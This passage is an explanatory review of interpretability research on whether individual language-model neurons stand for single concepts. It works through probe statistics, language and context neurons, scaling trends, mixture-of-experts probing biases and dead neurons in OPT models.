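So Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its offset in all seven models. The product was much more negative in the early layers. They take this to suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

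The evidence is quite indirect. In the idealised case, there are as many neurons as features, and each neuron fires for exactly one feature. The features are crowded in the space the neurons read from, which corresponds to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden layer. The researchers concede this and argue that crowding in one plausibly goes with crowding in the other. They also acknowledge that something other than superposition could have produced the pattern.

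*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) later studied neurons that have close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds. These neurons usually had clear meanings, and they too had large weights and large negative offsets compared with other neurons in the same layer. This is consistent with the earlier finding, which compared layers rather than neurons within a layer. A large negative offset keeps a neuron inactive unless its input matches its weights well, which would suit a neuron for one rare concept and a neuron for a thousand rare phrases equally well. We can't tell these apart from the weights alone, so we can't use the weights to estimate how many early neurons stand for a single concept.

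There is better evidence that early layers join tokens together. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used only the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer to calculate how strongly each token would attend to each possible earlier token, leaving position aside. For the token "iens", the top match in two of the twelve attention heads was "sap", as in "sapiens". They also measured how well each head's scores picked out real two-token sequences, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best head reached 0.88, though several were at or below chance. Other terms in the weights favoured nearby tokens. Together, the token matching and the preference for nearby tokens would bring "sap" to the position of "iens", where an MLP neuron could respond to the pair. But the analysis covers only attention, so it doesn't show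 how many pairs each neuron handles.

### Rare concepts and inflated scores

The phrase datasets hid the neurons' other meanings because of which negative examples they contained. The proportion of negative examples matters too, as it did for the weather neuron, and the effect is far larger when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens where a concept is present (recall r = 0.95) and on 5% of the tokens where it is absent (a false-positive rate f of 0.05). If the concept makes up a share p of the data, then

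precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The neuron stays the same in every row of this table:

| Share of positive tokens | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced data) | 95% | 0.95 |
| 20% (as in the compound-word data) | 83% | 0.88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.04 |

In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the rare concept would occur 100 times. The neuron would fire on 95 of these and on 4,995 other tokens.

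To reach 90% precision in the last row, the neuron could fire wrongly on only about one in 9,500 of the other tokens. Even a random sample of 8,000 negative examples from text would contain less than one such error on average, so a dataset of that size would be too small to check this.

Some measures fail to reveal the problem even when the concept is as rare in the data as it is in real text. Oikarinen and colleagues found that accuracy and AUC (the same 0.5-to-1 scale that Kamoda and colleagues used for attention heads) lose almost all ability to detect an over-broad label as the concept becomes rare. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on positive and negative cases, failed the same test. Suppose a neuron fires on every case of a one-in-1,000 concept and on an equal number of other tokens. Half its firings are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is 99.95%, while its F1 is 0.67.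 F1 is therefore the better choice, but only on data with the natural proportions. Probing datasets almost never have them, because researchers need enough positive examples to train on.

For example, the paper-title neuron scored an F1 above 0.95 although more than half of its firings were on section titles. Gurnee and colleagues point out that anyone building a dataset for titles is likely to use random non-title tokens as negative examples. A neuron might fire on all 15 title tokens and all 40 section-heading tokens in a paper of 10,000 tokens. In a test set of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random non-title tokens from such papers, only about four of the non-title tokens would come from headings, so the neuron's precision would be above 99%. In the paper itself, 15 of its 55 firings, or 27%, would be on the title.

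The title neuron and the "prime factors" neuron both had excellent scores and fired too often, but they need different corrections. Paper titles and section titles are both headings, so most people would probably accept the title neuron as a single-concept neuron with the wrong label. The "prime factors" neuron also fires on "International Covenant", and no single label could cover both. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by looking at what else made each neuron fire.

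### When no single neuron does well

A probe can also make a concept appear to be in superposition when it isn't. If the concept is a composite of others that have their own neurons, the best single neuron may detect it poorly while five neurons together detect it almost perfectly. A concept held in superposition can produce the same result.

The probed concept may be a union of narrower concepts, each with its own neuron. Suppose a model has five neurons, each of which fires for every athlete in one sport and for nothing else, and we probe for "athlete" in a dataset with equal numbers from each of the five sports. Each neuron has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33, while the sum of all five has an F1 of 1. This case is fairly easy to recognise because only one of the five neurons fires for any given athlete, whereas the three neurons for "social security" fired together.

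An intersection is harder to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. If the three properties are independent and each is true of half the people in the data, one person in eight has all three. Each neuron alone then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4, while a probe on all three makes no errors. The neurons also fire together on every positive example, as they would in superposition. Distinguishing an intersection from superposition requires examining what each neuron does on other inputs and deciding whether it has a meaning of its own.

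Olah gives an example in which a linear probe finds something that arguably isn't there. A small network has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or blue square. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the red neurons, though the network has no separate feature for redness. A one-neuron probe for "red" would do badly, even though every neuron in the network stands for one thing.

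A poor score for "athlete" or "red" may therefore mean only that the researcher's categories differ from the model's, not that the model lacks neurons for single concepts. Gurnee and colleagues probed for five kinds of athlete and found single neurons that responded to the names of each kind. When they averaged the activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, including its players. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to represent Canada.

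## Neurons for languages and programming languages: the strongest candidates

The "prime factors" neuron responded to far too many phrases to stand for a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues had more success with what they call context features, properties of all or most tokens in a passage, such as "this text is French" or "this is Python code". They probed for the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of GitHub files, and the type of source a passage came from. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that fired almost only in one context. The paper shows 24 of them, including neurons for French, the programming language Go, and US patent documents.

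### Why a language might get a neuron to itself

Knowing that a passage is in French helps a model predict every token in it, while recognising "prime factors" helps only briefly. Gurnee and colleagues point to toy models in which the features that reduce the loss most get their own neurons. That result holds for features with continuous values, and they say it is less clear whether the same is true of important on-off features.

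Common features also occur together more often, and sharing a neuron works worst when both features are present. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens occur together on 0.01% of tokens, but if each occurs on 20%, they occur together on 4%.

Evidence that a text is French builds up gradually, so a neuron's activation may work as something like a probability that the text is French. If so, a weak activation caused by partial evidence of French would look just like interference from another feature.

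These arguments only count against sharing a neuron with features that occur in French text. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Code and romance novels don't overlap, and the residual stream may already encode which kind of text the input is, so later layers could use that information to distinguish the two features. A French neuron could likewise respond to a rare pattern that never occurs in French, with almost no harm to the model's performance. So the theory gives a reason to expect no common second meaning, but it doesn't rule out rare ones.

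### Three lines of evidence

The probes had identified these neurons using activations averaged over whole passages, so the researchers next recorded the neurons' activations on every token. The French neuron fired on French tokens in general and rarely on anything else.

A neuron that fired on "dans" and "est" wherever they appeared would separate French from English without representing the language, so the researchers compared a neuron's activation on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", but neuron 1B.L6.N3108 (number 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model) fires on it only in Go code. This is strong evidence that the neuron doesn't just detect the token. It also counts against the neuron detecting some local Go idiom, because it would then fire on only some of the returns in Go code.

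The third test was ablation, which means setting one neuron to zero and comparing the loss across contexts. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and hardly changed it in other contexts.

The 8% effect is large for one neuron out of about 12,000. The lack of damage elsewhere mostly repeats what the activations had shown, because a neuron that hardly fires outside French is already near zero there, and setting it to zero can't do much. Average loss would also miss a rare second meaning. If a neuron had another use on one token in a million, and ablation tripled the loss on that token, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0002%.

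In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. That effect is 40 times smaller than in the smaller model, and the larger model has about 44 times as many neurons. This is roughly what we would see if larger models spread the same work over proportionally more neurons, but with only one neuron from each model, the match could easily be a coincidence. Later layers might also make up for the missing neuron, or the larger model might have more ways to detect French text.

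The neuron in the larger model can be just as monosemantic despite its smaller ablation effect. Ablation measures how much the model depends on a neuron, and removing a perfect French detector would have no effect if the model had another one. The smaller effect undermines the idea that one neuron is the model's only representation of French. It also makes ablation a weaker check in large models, because a real effect of 0.2% is harder to distinguish from the effect of removing an arbitrary neuron.

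### What the German neuron does

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed one context neuron through training. The neuron, number 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, detects German. A one-neuron probe reached an F1 of 0.97 at telling German from English in speeches from the European Parliament. (The probe's data contained only those two languages in equal amounts, so a neuron that also fired on Dutch would have scored just as well.)

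The researchers ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, which raised the fully trained model's loss on German by more than 10%. They then split this effect into a direct and an indirect part. To measure the direct effect, they saved the activations of all later layers from a normal run, then ran the model again with the neuron ablated and the saved activations restored, so the output could change only through what the neuron itself adds to it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later layers the activations they would have had with the neuron ablated.

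The German neuron has two large effects. It directly raises the probability of common German tokens and leaves common English ones almost unchanged. It also switches on neurons in later layers that complete German three-token sequences, and those neurons act only when it is active. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 such sequences. The researchers chose sequences for which the neuron mattered, so this figure doesn't measure its effect on German sequences in general. But the experiment shows that the model uses the neuron as a signal for German, which a probe can't establish.

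The German neuron was a good detector of German well before the model relied on it. In tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, the neuron reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%.

Quirke and colleagues found 229 other neurons, about 1.9% of the model's total, that distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at one or more checkpoints. Most gained this ability around checkpoint 10 and lost it soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. The 0.85 threshold is also less demanding than it sounds, since always answering "German" gives an F1 of 0.67 on this data. A count based on probe scores alone would therefore have included many neurons that the model hardly used.

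### French names, code comments and scripts

The context neurons don't match their languages exactly. The French neuron fires in non-French text on French names and other tokens closely associated with France. Many of the code neurons don't fire in comments, the notes for human readers inside a program. Gurnee and colleagues think such exceptions tend to confirm a neuron's main role.

This is convincing for the comments. Comments are mostly ordinary language, so "Go code, excluding comments" is at least as natural a concept as "text in a Go file". The French names are harder to classify, because they count as false firings if the concept is "this text is French" but not if it is "something French". Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning, as a cutlery neuron would respond to knives, forks and spoons.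 They admit that the distinction is subjective. Most people would probably accept French prose and French names as facets of one concept, but someone counting strictly could refuse to.

A neuron labeled with a language may actually respond to that language's script, and examples in the usual script might not reveal the error. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether language neurons in Llama and Gemma models follow the language or its script. They rewrote sentences from Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and identified the language neurons again. The original and new sets of neurons usually had a Jaccard similarity (members in common divided by all members) below 0.3. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the sets much less. Many "Hindi neurons" may therefore be neurons for Devanagari,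 the usual script for Hindi.

Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is a little strong, because two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their members. But the neurons specific to the native script clearly affect the model's output. When the researchers replaced the activations of the Hindi neurons with their averages on English text, Llama-3.2-1B switched to writing fluent English. Doing the same to random neurons left its predictions almost unchanged.

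A neuron that responds to a script such as Devanagari, rather than to a language, still stands for a single concept, so this distinction affects the neuron's label more than the count of single-concept neurons. Script alone can't explain the French neuron because French and English share an alphabet, though accented letters might contribute.

### What it would take to prove a single meaning

To prove that a neuron stands only for French, someone would have to define what counts as French and then rule out every other meaning. Reading examples can't rule out other meanings completely, but it can put an upper limit on how common they could be.

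Suppose a share q of a neuron's firings have a second meaning. A random sample of n firings misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for q, we get

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If n randomly chosen firings of a neuron all fit the label, we can be 95% confident that other meanings account for less than about 3/n of the neuron's firings. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how many patients took part and how thoroughly anyone looked. For neurons, it likewise matters how many firings were checked and how carefully, since a reader may see a second meaning and not recognise it.

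Suppose a French neuron fires on 1% of tokens, or 10 million times in a billion tokens. If 300 random firings are all French, other meanings make up less than 1% of the total, which could still be almost 100,000 firings. A phrase that occurs once in a million tokens accounts for 1,000 firings, so the neuron could respond to nearly 100 such phrases and stay under 1%. Ruling out more than one such phrase would require 30,000 random firings, all French. At five seconds each, reading them would take about 42 hours for one neuron.

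The same 100 phrases would be obvious in a neuron whose main meaning was just as rare, because they would account for 99% of its firings. The French neuron's main meaning is so common that the phrases are hard to notice. Language neurons may seem to stand so clearly for a single concept partly because this test is weakest for them.

Sampling only firings outside French text would help. If 100,000 of the 10 million firings are outside French, our phrase accounts for 1% of those, and a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including it. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest reading the strongest firings in kinds of text that should contain little French. But someone still has to separate French names and quotations from real second meanings, and the sample has to be large enough to contain the rare phrase.

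### Language neurons in newer models

Later studies have looked for language neurons in much larger numbers, usually with a score called LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each neuron, LAPE takes the share of tokens in each language on which the activation is positive, rescales these shares to numbers pₖ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

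H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores ln 7, or 1.95, and a neuron active in only one scores 0. A neuron equally active in only two languages scores 0.69, which is still low.

These studies don't measure what share of neurons are language-specific, because the researchers choose the share in advance. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the standard procedure selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, even if several languages share some of them. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects between 1% and 5%. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) scored how well each neuron worked as a classifier for a language, but also selected a fixed number from the top and bottom of the ranking.

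*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LAPE selected exactly 4,587 neurons in both Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. That number is set mechanically as 1% of the total, which is about 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

The paper proposes a method based on the strength of activations. For every pair of languages, the method measures how much the distributions of a neuron's activations overlap. It then selects neurons whose activations for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those for the rest. The cut-off, the lowest 1% of overlap values, is again a choice. With this cut-off, the method found 2,972 neurons for single languages in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.65% of the total.

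The researchers tested these neurons by ablating all those for one language at once, either setting them to zero or replacing each activation with its average in the other languages:

| Language | Neurons | Share of all MLP neurons | Loss increase, set to zero | Loss increase, set to other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 915 | 0.20% | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| French | 780 | 0.17% | 0.30 | 1.21 |
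| Spanish | 616 | 0.13% | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| Japanese | 247 | 0.05% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 0.04% | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| English | 188 | 0.04% | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Chinese | 27 | 0.006% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As a group, the selected neurons are very specific to their own language. Replacing their activations raised the loss by an average of 1.198 in that language and 0.006 in the others. A loss increase of 1.2 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token falls to about 30% of what it was. Shifting random neurons by an equivalent amount raised the loss by only 0.013 in every language.

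This doesn't show that each neuron stands for a single language. The damage could come mostly from the most selective neurons in a group. The comparison also covered only seven languages, so a "French" neuron might fire just as strongly on Italian. 70% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text. As a group, they were more active in the other six languages, so many would be better described as neurons for text that isn't English.

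Almost no neurons were specific to Chinese. Of the neurons that the method linked to Chinese, 93% were also linked to another language, usually Japanese. Ablating the 232 neurons shared by only those two languages raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many characters, which fits Verma and colleagues' finding that these neurons track the writing system.

The choice of method matters as much as the cut-off. LAPE and the newer method agreed on only 989 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. These were the most selective. Ablating them harmed the model's performance in their own language about 200 times as much as in the others. For the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE picked, the ratio was about 5. Most neurons in the standard 1% therefore have a fairly weak preference for their language.

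The evidence for programming languages is more mixed. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports neurons specialised for single programming languages, which it checked by ablation, and others that matter for code in general. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English. For some of the programming languages, removing the neurons selected for that language hurt performance on it no more than on others, which suggests that the languages share them. This doesn't contradict the Go neuron in Pythia, because LAPE selects neurons in bulk, and one neuron that responds to a single language could easily go unnoticed among hundreds that several languages share.

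## Single-neuron probes across model sizes and architectures

Zeroing a French neuron did far more damage in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest, but that compares only one neuron from each. Gurnee and colleagues also compared all seven models on every concept they had labelled, to see whether larger models use fewer neurons to represent a concept. If they do, single-concept neurons might become more common as models grow.

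### From 256 neurons to one

For each concept, layer and model, the researchers trained a series of probes on progressively fewer neurons, from 256 down to one. If F1 barely falls, one neuron carries most of what the layer encodes about the concept, while a steep fall means the model spreads the concept over many neurons. They took the best layer's F1 on held-out data and averaged it over the concepts in each category.

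| Category | Examples | What happened in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | Python, Go | Concentrated in fewer neurons |
| Facts about people | occupation, sex, whether alive | Concentrated in fewer neurons |
| Parts of speech | noun, adverb | Barely changed |
| Compound words | "blood pressure" | Barely changed |
| The simplest text features | properties of the token's spelling | Apparently most concentrated in the smallest models |

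On average, concepts became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, but individual concepts varied. For some, only the larger models had a neuron that detected the concept well. Many hardly changed, and others gained and lost such a neuron across model sizes with no clear pattern.

At least one concept, the falsehood of a statement, never became concentrated in a few neurons. The researchers had hoped to find a neuron for it, but sparse probes did poorly, and it took about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy in the best layer. They suspected that even this probe was detecting an unexpected word rather than a falsehood.

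The researchers used each name at most three times so that a few famous people couldn't dominate the results. In the largest model, they found neurons that tracked a person's sex and whether the person was alive. But ablating individual neurons of this kind hardly reduced the model's ability to classify people by sex, occupation or whether they were alive. Earlier layers may already have computed the fact, or other neurons may carry the same information.

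### Rarer features and narrower neurons

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes, which push the probe scores in opposite directions.

The first explanation comes from a hypothesis that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. They suggested that models learn features in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and that larger models learn more of them. A feature's value depends on how often it occurs and how much it helps each time. Suppose that recognising nouns lowers the loss by 0.1 on one token in ten, which averages to 0.01 per token over all text. If knowing a particular footballer's sport lowers the loss by 3 on one token in ten million, the average is only 0.0000003. Even a small model will then learn to recognise nouns, but only a larger one will learn the footballer's sport. This would explain why results for parts of speech are similar at every model size and results for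 facts about people aren't.

The second cause is neuron splitting, in which a larger model can have several narrow neurons in place of a smaller model's one broad neuron. Elhage and colleagues had also seen this in their SoLU models. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for it, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online.

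With invented numbers, we can see what this does to a probe. Take 1,000 tokens in capitals, of which 500 are abbreviations, 300 are constants and 200 are shouting:

| Neuron | Precision | Recall | F1 for "all capitals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: all capitals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Large model: abbreviations | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Large model: constants | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Large model: shouting | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

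The best one-neuron score falls from 1 to 0.67, even though the number of single-concept neurons rises from one to three. A probe on all three neurons would score 1 again, as with the neurons for separate sports. Someone who saw only these scores might therefore conclude that the larger model spreads the concept more widely.

A high score can also be misleading, since the compound-word neurons had excellent scores but many meanings. The number of single-concept neurons could therefore increase while scores fall, and there could be none even if scores stay high.

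A steady average can also hide neurons that are broader or narrower than their grammatical labels. In the largest model, a neuron that the researchers found by probing for passive verbs fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns. Another, found by probing for verbs in general, fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

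The sweep measures how well the probes perform, not how the neurons formed, so it does not directly support either cause. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing for splitting by trying to predict a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. They also suggest following neurons through training.

Scores may rise with model size partly because larger models have more neurons to search. The largest model has over 40 times as many as the smallest, so a search of it has many more chances to find a good match. The researchers compared their probes with a baseline of k random mixtures of a layer's neurons. This baseline controls for how much the layer as a whole encodes about a concept, but when k = 1 it compares the best of thousands of neurons with a single random mixture. Their fairer comparison, of the best neurons with the best mixtures, covered only compound words. A larger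 search can't be the only factor, because it should have helped every category, and scores for the simplest text features fell.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The Pythia models are dense, which means that every token passes through every neuron of every MLP. Many newer models instead have a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer contains a number of smaller MLPs, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector x, picks the experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights gᵢ. The layer's output is

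y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the chosen experts. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks two. A softmax over all four scores gives the winners weights of 0.64 and 0.24, so the output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). The model doesn't compute the other two experts at all, which saves time.

A neuron in an expert can fire only on tokens that the router sends there. If those tokens have something in common, the neuron has fewer opportunities to acquire a second meaning. The model also has many more neurons to share its features among. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether this makes the neurons less polysemantic, using six dense and six mixture-of-experts models. Here are six of the twelve, with neuron counts that follow from the models' published dimensions:

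| Model | Layers | Experts per layer (active) | Neurons per layer that a token uses | All MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 16 | dense | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| OLMo-7B | 32 | dense | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 (8) | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | dense | 9,728 | 350,208 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 (8) | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 (2) | 28,672 | 3,670,016 |

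OLMoE-1B-7B has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. It is similar to OLMo-1B in number of layers and neurons used per token, but it has eight times as many neurons in total.

The researchers probed for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 features of program code, such as loops and comments, and 10 features of plain text, such as capitals and digits. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained probes on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons, choosing the neurons by mean difference, and kept a quarter of the tokens for testing. In a dense model, they probed every layer and reported the best one. In a mixture-of-experts model, they probed every expert in every layer, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert, and reported the best expert.

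With one neuron (k = 1), the experts often scored close to their best result with any number of neurons. The dense models scored lower in all four categories of concept, and the gap was widest at k = 1. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total and uses roughly seven times as many per token, so a larger total parameter count can't explain the difference. The models that used the smallest share of their experts for each token scored best. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

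Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic, though they don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic. In a plain-language summary of *The Expert Strikes Back* for the machine-learning conference ICML, they make the slightly stronger claim that individual units in sparsely routed models tend to respond to one concept at a time.

### A neuron for the concept, or one concept for the neuron

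That conclusion doesn't follow from the probes. A good one-neuron probe shows that a neuron detects the concept, but the neuron may also respond to other concepts, as the "prime factors" example showed. An expert neuron that fires on every noun and also on closing brackets in Python will get an excellent score when tested on nouns and other words from Wikipedia, because the test data contains no Python.

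Herbst and colleagues didn't record what else their best neurons fired on in ordinary text. None of their 58 concepts is a specific phrase or a rare fact, the kinds of feature most likely to share neurons.

The study also could not have estimated what share of neurons stand for one concept. It selects only the best neuron for each concept, which is at most 58 of the 4.7 million neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or about 0.001%. Even if all 58 were perfectly monosemantic, that would not show how many of the others are.

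### The luck of a larger search

Searching more neurons for a match raises the best score even if the neurons are no more specific to single concepts. Suppose one neuron in 500,000 happens to match a given concept very well, in both OLMo-1B and OLMoE. The chance that the model contains at least one such neuron is 23% for OLMo-1B and 88% for OLMoE, which has more neurons. OLMoE would therefore do much better on most concepts.

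The number of neurons can't explain all of the results, because the sparser models scored best even though Mixtral has 3.5 times as many neurons as OLMoE. But the search over experts adds a second problem, which gets worse as routing gets sparser.

The researchers test a dense layer on all 1,250 held-out tokens for a concept, but they test an expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert gets about 312 test tokens in Mixtral, 156 in OLMoE and 78 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing the best expert, so the researchers presumably chose it using the reported test scores. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how well the chosen expert would do on new tokens.

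To see how much luck could matter, imagine that every layer and every expert in every model truly classifies 80% of tokens correctly. The binomial distribution then gives these typical values for the best one (treating the tests as independent):

| Model | Layers or experts tested | Test tokens for each | Best accuracy, by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 86% |
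| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

These identical components reproduce the main pattern in the paper, in which the experts outperform the dense model and sparser routing increases the advantage. The gap would also shrink at larger k, because a probe that is already 95% accurate can gain little more by chance. The gap between OLMo-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall from 13 points to about 4.

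This doesn't show that the reported advantage is luck, and the real difference may well be larger than chance could produce. Real routers send some experts far fewer tokens than others, which makes lucky scores more likely, but a probe with few training tokens also tends to be worse, which lowers the experts' scores. Herbst and colleagues describe no correction for the wider search, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from cleaner neurons. One possible control would be to cut the dense layers into blocks the size of an expert, test each block on a small random subset of the tokens, and report the best block. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the luck more directly.

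### What the router has already done

Testing an expert's neurons only on the tokens that reach it makes high scores easier to get in two other ways. One is that tokens sent elsewhere don't lower the neurons' scores. Suppose that 10% of nouns reach a certain expert, and one of its neurons fires on all of them and on nothing else. The neuron's F1 is 1 among the expert's own tokens but only 0.18 over all text, because its recall there is 0.1. Such a neuron might well stand for a single concept, so it is reasonable to ignore the other nouns when looking for single-concept neurons. But the comparison with dense models is uneven, because a dense neuron must fire on nouns of every kind to get the same score.

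The other is that the router, rather than the neurons, may do the classifying. The data starts out balanced, but an expert may receive mostly positive examples. If a share p of its tokens are positive, a probe that always predicts positive gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.67 for balanced data and 0.95 when p is 90%. Concepts such as "all digits" are especially susceptible because they depend only on the token, and a router could easily send most numbers to the same few experts. The paper doesn't report the balance after filtering. If the researchers didn't restore it, picking the best expert would favour experts that receive mostly positive examples, regardless of what their neurons do.

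It is also doubtful whether experts receive such coherent input. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied routing in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, two of the models that Herbst and colleagues had probed. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert for one domain would have all 20 features in a single cluster, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. In the deepest layer tested of each model, the average expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert, for example, handled both C preprocessor directives (instructions to the compiler of a programming language) and herbs and spices.

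Lasy and colleagues suggest that routers send unrelated topics to the same expert because these topics seldom occur together and so interfere less, which is also why unrelated features can share a neuron. A neuron in the expert for C directives and spices might respond to both or to only one. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert could keep its features on separate neurons even if the router sends it a mixture of topics.

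Herbst and colleagues had also used a language model to label whole experts, and most of the labels scored an F1 above 0.8 at distinguishing ten examples of an expert's activity from ten of other experts' activity. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE, the mean F1 was 0.31, and 19% of the experts scored zero because their labels were too narrow. Much of the drop may come from a harder test. Only 15% of the examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26, compared with 0.67 in the earlier test, and the model that judged the matches had stricter instructions. Lasy and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. But the first set came from the examples on which each expert had its largest effect, and the same kind of selection made polysemantic neurons seem to human raters to stand for a single concept.

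## Neurons that never fire and neurons that detect one token in OPT models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded when each neuron in a layer fired, whereas a probe finds only the best neuron for a chosen concept. They studied Meta AI's OPT models, an open counterpart to GPT-3, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the largest model, they found 5,351 neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP neurons, that fire almost only on a handful of tokens. They also found layers in which most neurons never fired.

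### Why exact zeros help

All OPT models use ReLU (Zhang, Roller et al., *OPT*, 2022), so a neuron that doesn't fire adds nothing to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore list every token on which a neuron fired without choosing an activation threshold.

This method avoids several choices that caused problems in the earlier studies. It uses no labelled datasets or human readers. The negative examples are all the other tokens in the sample, in their natural proportions, so a narrow dataset couldn't make a neuron like the one for "prime factors" appear to have only one meaning. However, the method finds only concepts that a program can look up, such as a token's identity or its position in the text.

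For most of their experiments, Voita and colleagues used more than 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, maths problems and code. They used over 20 million to look for dead neurons, adding sources such as European Parliament speeches, legal texts and medical abstracts.

### Dead neurons

A neuron counted as dead if it never fired on the larger sample. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of each model, and larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

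The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It applies LayerNorm after each block, while the other OPT models apply it before, so this small design difference may be enough to prevent dead neurons.

Some of these neurons may fire only on rare inputs. By the rule of three, a neuron that doesn't fire on 20 million randomly chosen tokens probably fires on fewer than one in 6.7 million. OPT's training text had about 180 billion tokens, so the neuron's trigger could still have occurred up to 27,000 times in training. The limit is looser for real text, where triggers tend to cluster. Voita and colleagues accept that these neurons may respond to rare inputs, and think this would support their view that early layers have neurons dedicated to specific concepts. But a neuron that fires once in ten million tokens could still fire for several unrelated reasons.

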